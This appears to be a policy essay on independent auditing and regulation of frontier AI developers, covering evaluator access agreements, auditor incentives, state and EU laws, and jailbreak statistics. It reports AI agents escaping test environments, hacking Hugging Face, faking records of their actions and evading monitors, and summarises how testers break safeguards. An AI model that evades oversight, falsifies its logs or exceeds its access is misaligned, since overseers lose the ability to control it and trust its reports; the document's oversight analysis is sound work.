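An auditor's independence can depend on the details of its agreement with the company, as Apollo's terms with OpenAI show. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable. When Apollo publishes its conclusions, OpenAI may remove supporting evidence that is confidential, and Apollo may then explain how the removal weakens its case.

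Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in August. If Apollo has the logs for that week, it can look for the gap and report it. If it doesn't, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report that the system was switched off.

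METR may set its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope. Transluce has six weeks for its work, and it and OpenAI plan to add about eight more in early 2027. During that second period, Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

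### The objections and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would make it hard for an engineer to report her own manager discreetly.

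Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team, and that it gives different assessors very different amounts of time and access. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is worth knowing, although its complaint rests largely on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published themselves.)

thezvi points to a more basic gap. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's primary job. All four could be excellent and still leave the public unable to tell whether OpenAI ran the tests its framework requires before it released a model.

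OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that there is a procedure for getting statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

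The lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI signed an agreement that differed from what Altman had promised, although it is reasonable for a pilot to start small and OpenAI has real secrets to protect. In late September, Apollo had argued that outside testing is meaningful only if testers have the same access as employees. Seven weeks later, it accepted much less and called the pilot an ambitious first step. Apollo may have judged that some access was better than none, as many people in its position would. Its decision also shows how little an evaluator can insist on when the company can turn to someone else.

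### What Anthropic offers

A month before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic accepted broader terms for METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees got office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

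Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require removals in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing the removed material. Anthropic initially wanted more control. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing their trade secrets.

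Few other evaluators at Anthropic will have as much freedom as METR, which has the highest of three tiers of access the company is developing. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove material and they can dispute the removals.

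Anthropic also has an agreement with Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and assess whether they behave as intended. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. The non-profits Anthropic was negotiating with would use their own money. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture clearly does not meet.

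Their concern has a precedent in the energy company Enron, which in 2000 paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and slightly more for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts from investors in accounts that Andersen had approved. Congress then banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. Accenture, which began as Andersen's consulting arm, had separated from it before the collapse.

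Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks this comparison works against Anthropic. He points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people who must read everything an employee can read and also design their own tests will inevitably leave much of it unread.

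Another, larger difference is that a bank's examiners work for a public authority. The bank may help pay for them through a levy, but it can't choose them, send them away or edit their conclusions. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to this independence on access and publication, but Anthropic still chose its examiner.

### Three dismissals

Auditors gain little from access to staff who are afraid to talk. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni has said he also worked on that investigation.

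Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, described in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before passing them on.

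OpenAI gave a different account in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. It said the investigation had also uncovered a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, which it did not specify. OpenAI denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

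Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reports that most commentators outside the company believed the researchers, but those commentators hadn't seen the evidence either. The three may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced more leniently against less outspoken employees.

Some of the damage to future audits is the same whichever account is true. An engineer who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outside evaluators will probably say less to the next evaluator. OpenAI could reduce this by giving staff written rules, with examples, on what they may tell evaluators. It could also let an outside lawyer read the file and confirm, without giving details, whether the breach involved anything those rules would allow.

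### The evaluators' money and size

METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute fund it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR reported commitments of around $71 million in six months in an August 2026 funding notice listed on its *Updates* page.

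METR can thus financially afford to annoy a developer, but a developer that stopped cooperating could still cut off access to the internal models and records METR studies. Donors may also influence an evaluator, perhaps in the opposite direction, because people who give to research on catastrophic risks may be more willing to fund alarming results. METR's record is somewhat reassuring on this point, since it agreed with Anthropic in its November review that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

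Apollo Research has had a harder time raising money. At the end of 2024, its leaders were still spending a lot of their time on fundraising and looking for long-term donations of at least $1 million, according to its own update (Apollo Research, 2024). In January 2026, it became a public benefit corporation, a company that may make a profit but has a public purpose in its charter. It now sells Watcher, which monitors coding agents for other companies.

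Apollo's commercial interests could bias its assessment of OpenAI in either direction. Apollo has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, and its home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, includes praise from an OpenAI co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist. But one of Apollo's tasks is to judge whether OpenAI would detect subversive reasoning, and finding that a leading developer's monitoring is weak might help Apollo sell Watcher. These interests don't mean that Apollo will get the answer wrong, but its reports should state who paid for the six researchers' time and whether OpenAI buys anything else from Apollo.

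Goodfire's position is the most awkward. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. thezvi thinks its project looks a lot like contract work. Since OpenAI's researchers are the main readers of the findings, it seems fairer to call Goodfire a useful consultant than an auditor in this case.

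These organisations are also small compared with the companies they examine. Apollo had three people in its San Francisco office in May 2026 and hoped to have at least ten by the end of the year, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Sending six people into OpenAI for four months is a major commitment for an organisation of that size, and it can't easily withdraw halfway through if the access is worse than expected.

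### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The strongest experimental evidence that such pressures change auditors' reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants likely to pollute heavily must have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant traditionally hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants in the study to new rules.

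Under these rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. Each auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements. A separate technical team then measured the same pollutants again at some of the plants, chosen at random, in visits called back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

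The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors working under it reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

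Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. The false reports therefore can't have come mainly from a lack of skill or from a few dishonest firms. The plants got random assignment, central payment and back-checks as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed or whether central payment would work alone.

### What carries over to AI

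The basic incentive is the same, since an auditor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks her to be. She can choose an easier test, describe a failure as an isolated case, or accept an explanation she would have questioned elsewhere. These choices may be harder to catch than the readings auditors invented in Gujarat, because they wouldn't look like fraud.

Back-checks could catch some misleading results. Suppose an auditor of an AI company reports 50 results, 5 of which she has made to look better than they were. A second team that repeats 10 of the 50 at random has about a 69% chance of including at least one of those 5 (1 − 45/50 × 44/49 × … × 36/41 ≈ 0.69). The second team would need the same version of the model and the same settings, and could also use the digital fingerprints in the biology clause to check this.

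But many conclusions about AI are judgements rather than measurements. Two experts can honestly disagree about whether training rewarded subversion. A back-check can show that one of them skipped half the training tasks, but not that her judgement was wrong. Paying auditors for agreeing with the back-check, as in Gujarat's second year, could even do harm, because it would reward them for guessing what a colleague will say.

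There are also very few auditors to assign. METR alone appears in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes. If only four organisations can assess whether a model might escape control, and one has a commercial tie to the company, only three remain for the lottery, which may often select the one the company would have picked anyway. Even so, the company would know that it could not replace that organisation after a harsh report, which was probably a large part of why assignment worked in Gujarat.

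Secrecy makes it harder to change auditors. An evaluator who has seen how one developer trains its models knows things that rivals would pay for, whereas a factory inspector learns little that would help a competing factory. AI companies worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A second team for back-checks would double the number of people who must keep the developer's secrets.

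Finally, the factories knew that a regulator with the power to close them would receive their reports. An honest audit of an AI company will not have the same effect on its behaviour if nobody acts on the result.

### Which remedies would help

**Pooled funding** removes the direct payment from developer to auditor. Developers would contribute to a common fund based on, for example, how much computing power they use for training, and an independent board would pay the auditors. Similarly, listed companies in the US already pay a fee that supports the body supervising their auditors. If six AI developers contributed $5 million a year each, the fund could pay for a $3 million audit of each developer and have $12 million left for training new auditors and writing tests. The fund should also buy the computing power auditors need, so that they don't depend on credits from the company they are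 examining.

But the pool would do little on its own. If the developer still picks the auditor, an auditor paid from the pool still needs to please the developer to get the next job. METR's refusal of company money has the same limit, because it solves the payment problem for one organisation but developers can still choose who audits them.

**Assignment by a third party** deals with that choice, and I would be the more important reform even if payment stayed as it is.

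A government testing institute or the fund's board could assign the auditors. The developer could object if it gave a reason, such as a team member's recent work for a rival, but could not nominate a replacement. Because so few organisations are qualified, the institute might do better to assign mixed teams than single organisations. Six assessors from three organisations are less likely to share a blind spot than six from one, and no single employer could lose the whole contract for being strict.

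Accreditation can keep out auditors who lack the skills or have commercial conflicts of interest. A rule against auditors having other significant business with the developer, like the one in the evaluators' open letter, would stop Accenture from examining Anthropic but let it examine companies it doesn't work with. Accreditation could also increase the number of auditors, because a new organisation could prove its competence without first winning a developer's favour. However, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want their planned Standards Authority to accredit auditors, which would let the companies under examination decide who can examine them. A public register of auditors would avoid this.

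**Rotation** limits how close auditors and staff can become. In the US, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must hand over after five years, and the EU generally requires the company to change its audit firm after ten. Embedded assessors currently risk leaving too soon. Apollo's four months at OpenAI may end just as its team has learned where to find what it needs. It would make more sense to keep an organisation in place for several years and replace two of its six people each year, so that nobody stays longer than three. Assessors could also agree not to take a job at the company for a year after they leave.

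A neutral referee would settle disputes about what a company may remove from a report. Practices for handling such removals have varied widely within a single year. After the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. For its review of four companies' internal models, METR let each company approve which non-public information could appear. Anthropic's October terms are better because METR can object publicly.

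When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the complete version and assessed the scope of the removals from the public version and whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. But if the reviewer also judges the removals and disagrees with the company, the public has only one organisation's word against the other's. A retired judge with a technical adviser could read the disputed passages and decide within two weeks whether each belongs to an agreed category of permitted removals, such as customer data.

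This is probably the easiest remedy to start with. It needs no new law or additional evaluators, and only two more people would need access. OpenAI and its four assessors could appoint someone before the first reports appear. They could also agree that the company may remove evidence but never findings. Readers would then learn that a model had got past a monitor, even if they might not learn how.

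## What obliges companies to comply?

By December 2026, the rules for frontier developers ranged from promises with no penalty to a European law with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. The table lists the main ones, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Who it covers | What it requires | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | An auditor the company chooses | None | Signed 29 September 2026; first deadline 31 December 2026 |
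| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state recognition | Expertise and independence | A state agency | Loss of recognition | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
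| New York RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Much the same duties | A state office; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same companies | The same duties, plus a yearly outside audit | An auditor the company hires; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million | Registration from 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; the strictest duties start at 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce severe risks, report incidents, secure the model | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

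How the rules rank depends partly on their purpose. The EU can impose much larger fines than Illinois, but only Illinois will require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to ensure that the models do not hack other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes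 sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The National Law Review points out that the Accord creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency. The Accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test and whether anyone will see the results. A company could hire a lenient consultant, keep the report secret and still comply.

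The companies agreed on some dates when they met administration officials on 3 December, CNA reports. By 31 December 2026, they are to hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a process for their controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. These dates make it easier to check whether the companies are following the Accord, since anyone can ask the six companies in January for the names of their auditors. But there is no date for a first audit report, and each company writes its own minimum standards.

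A company that misrepresents its compliance with the Accord may still face legal consequences. US consumer law prohibits deceptive statements in business, so a company could be sued for telling customers it had passed an independent audit when it had not. The legal risk would be much lower for a company that ignored the Accord and made no claims about complying.

### Optional audits in California

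California has started to regulate AI auditors before requiring anyone to use them. On 9 September 2026, the governor signed SB 813 and a companion act, AB 1405, on registering AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors whose expertise in AI risk the state recognises. The final text lets these organisations charge the developers they examine market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation over conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity.

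No developer has to hire an auditor. An earlier version of the bill offered an incentive, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model had injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final act, an audit is merely relevant evidence in such a case. It might help the developer if it found no problems, or the victim if it found a problem that the developer then ignored.

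Dropping the presumption was probably right, because nobody yet knows how reliable these auditors will be. But it leaves developers little reason to volunteer. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, also calls the framework voluntary. The two acts may be most useful to other states, which could choose from California's list of vetted auditors.

### Writing a framework and following it

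SB 53, California's main law on frontier models, took effect in January 2026. It replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of that bill objected to new liability for harm, a mandatory built-in way to shut models down, and identity checks on customers of cloud computing services. SB 53 has none of these. It requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it, but lets them decide most of the content.

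Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law bars employers from retaliating against staff who report catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that across US states, the strictest bills have failed, while more modest ones that resemble existing industry practice have passed.

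The main weakness is that nobody routinely checks whether a developer follows its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom, who signed the law, saying it "does a little, not enough".

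New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) considers the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, except for the Illinois audits. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days and puts an office in its financial regulator in charge. But the act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the state lacks one of the few ways to learn about violations a company wants to hide.

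### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Its governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act requires a yearly audit from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on frameworks, including whether it has followed its own framework.

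The auditor can see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the act, and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The final report must describe the auditor's methods and evidence and any material departures from the rules. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

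Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, but the act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would count. The auditor's fee may not depend on the findings, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Illinois could avoid this by letting its emergency management agency, which administers the act, assign the auditors.

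There may also be too few auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the act describes a profession that doesn't exist. The act requires auditors to have experience with experts in frontier model safety, and the handful of organisations that have it are already busy. If they can't take on the work, large accounting firms could hire a few specialists and mostly check whether the paperwork is in order.

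A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but theft of the weights or loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law.

The July break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it would probably qualify only under the act's clause on deception. That clause applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Some of OpenAI's agents did fake records of their actions, and the test was about hacking rather than deception. But lawyers could dispute whether the faked records showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the company would have to decide whether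 to report within three days. A duty to report every unauthorised entry into another company's systems would be easier to apply.

The act protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so it would not have protected the three OpenAI researchers for talking to METR, even if they had worked in Illinois. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

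### Fines large enough to matter

The penalties in Illinois are small for the companies it regulates. The maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, which a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns in about 80 minutes. If skipping a month of safety tests would bring this developer an extra $50 million, it would gain $47 million even if it were certain to pay the fine. A prosecutor may be able to prove several violations, and bad publicity could cost more than the fine, but the fine alone would not deter the company.

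The EU could fine the same developer up to $600 million, or 3% of its worldwide revenue. Skipping the tests would lose the developer money on average if the chance of a maximum fine were more than about 8% (50/600). The Commission will rarely impose the maximum, and it must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data, with some exceptions for open models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must also test them (including by simulating attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their infrastructure secure. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025,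 and companies have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it.

A provider can use the EU's code of practice to show that it meets these duties. If it signs, the AI Office mainly checks whether it keeps the code's commitments. Signing may also reduce a fine. A provider that signs can still be found in breach, because only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for these models. A provider that refuses to sign, as Meta did, can expect more questions.

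In one respect, the American laws are stronger than the EU's, because California and Illinois require large developers to address the risks of models they use only in-house. Illinois requires a summary of those risks every three months unless the company arranges another reasonable schedule. The EU's duties depend on a company putting a model on the European market, so it is uncertain how far they apply to a research model that is never released, like the one that ran most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

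### Breaking a promise and breaking a rule

Under the three state laws, a large developer can be punished for violating its own framework, even if a competitor does the same thing legally. Suppose one company promises 14 days of testing before each release but tests a model for only 12. Another promises "appropriate" testing and stops after 3 days. The first has broken its framework and could owe a million dollars, while the second has probably complied. If a common rule required 14 days, both would violate it, the second far more seriously.

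This gives lawyers a reason to remove numbers from frameworks. A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. In Illinois, it must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but no authority has to approve the change. Auditors under the Illinois act don't judge whether the promise was adequate, so an auditor could truthfully report, for example, that a model met xAI's lenient limit on lying.

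In *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way out of a dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may be harmed. SB 53 lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public authorities can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better laws. They also say that California needs to build on SB 53 by strengthening outside evaluation and getting enough information about serious incidents.

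I find the argument convincing for thresholds that nobody yet knows how to set, such as how much help with biology is too much.

It is less convincing where companies have no special need to differ. Every developer could report an escaped agent within the same number of hours and keep its logs for the same number of years. Illinois already combines the two approaches, since each company sets its own thresholds but all have the same deadline for reporting incidents. Lawmakers could gradually set more common requirements as they see which practices work. California's approach still lacks much of the "verify" half, because no developer there has to undergo an audit.

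### Bills in Congress

Several bipartisan bills in Congress would make audits compulsory nationwide, but none had become law when Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reviewed them in November 2026. The Great American AI Act, released on 4 June, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

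The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed on 23 July. Republican Jay Obernolte of California sponsors the bill, and its five original cosponsors include Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

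This bill would require an outside organisation to decide whether a company's safety protocols reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The auditor would thus judge the quality of the protocols as well as the company's compliance with them. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

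The government would license competing auditors and could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, expects competition to improve the auditors' methods, but it could also reward leniency. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks could choose which agencies rated their mortgage securities, and many of the securities with top ratings later failed. The threat of losing a licence would help only if the government regularly rechecked the auditors' work. Fathom's own criticism is that the government should be able to make companies close gaps early instead of waiting until a catastrophe is imminent.

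The most difficult political question is how a federal law would affect state laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards rather than rules that vary by state. In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026) on 16 September, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups instead asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Illinois has already prepared for such a minimum. If a federal law requires equivalent audits and incident reports, the state can let developers comply with that law instead, and breaking it would then also violate the Illinois act. Companies would avoid a second audit, and the state would keep its power to sue.

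### California's case against OpenAI

A state can also use older laws that aren't specific to AI. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models it tested were dangerous but used a flawed environment without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that he accuses the company of ignoring or missing earlier signs that agents were escaping. No court has ruled on his claims.

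Bonta also refers to 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

The suit alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing. It also alleges that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

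It also seeks $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. Eighty incidents would come to $200,000, but each misleading statement might count separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of a medical implant. The total was so high because the company had distributed so many misleading communications.

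According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaving agents. He said the company would continue to work with the attorney general on industry-wide standards.

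If every laboratory has the same problem, that supports a common containment rule, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own tests. Neither claim relies on SB 53's penalty clause. One possible reason is that the older laws let a court order changes in how OpenAI works, which may matter more to the state than a $1 million fine. But a court order could take years, would come after the damage and would bind only OpenAI.

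### Voluntary or compulsory?

Speed is the best argument for voluntary rules. The Accord's companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, whereas Illinois gave developers almost 18 months before the first audits. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord a significant positive step because every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of review. Companies can also change their methods as soon as they find better ones. The National Law Review notes that a general duty to have effective controls may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, although a law can also impose a general duty.

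The case against voluntary rules is that companies can stop complying when it becomes expensive, which is when the rules matter most. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause even though it had been one of the strictest companies. In their letter to the Senate, the groups argued that developers had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary audits cover only what companies allow. Voluntary rules also give an advantage to competitors that refuse to sign.

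Some companies seem to agree that promises are not enough. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois act, and OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements. They may support such rules partly because they can afford to comply more easily than smaller rivals can, but a careful company also gains if the law binds its competitors.

The Accord allows for later laws, and its audits would be a useful trial for them. The companies have all of 2027 before the first Illinois audits begin. If they publish their auditors' methods and findings that year, lawmakers can require only the checks that found real problems.

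## How secure are AI systems in practice?

Auditors who look for real problems in 2027 will probably find some. Government testers have got past the safeguards of every AI system they have attacked, and by September 2026 four large developers had confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. A good deal of evidence is public about misuse and about agents that exceed their authority, less about hijacking, and very little about how well developers protect their models' weights.

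### Misuse

The UK AI Security Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public summary of tests that began in November 2023. Universal jailbreaks matter more than a single failure because they work on a range of harmful requests.

Experts now take longer to break AI systems, at least for some models and some kinds of request. For biological misuse, they needed 40 times as long to break one leading system as to break another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Xander Davies, who works at the institute, similarly reports that the expert time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within half a year.

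If an expert charges $200 an hour, the cost of a jailbreak has risen from about $33 to $1,400. That would deter a casual attacker, but it is a small expense for anyone who can afford a laboratory. The attacker can also sell the technique to others until the developer fixes the problem.

Protection is also uneven. Davies reports that it took 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Models with published weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were hardly any better protected, since differences in capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance. Developers therefore can't expect the next model to be safer just because it is more capable. They have to add protection deliberately, and so far they have done so mostly where they fear a catastrophe.

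These times come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about the newest ones. They also measure how long skilled testers needed. Most criminals would take longer, though a foreign intelligence service might not.

### Filters around the model

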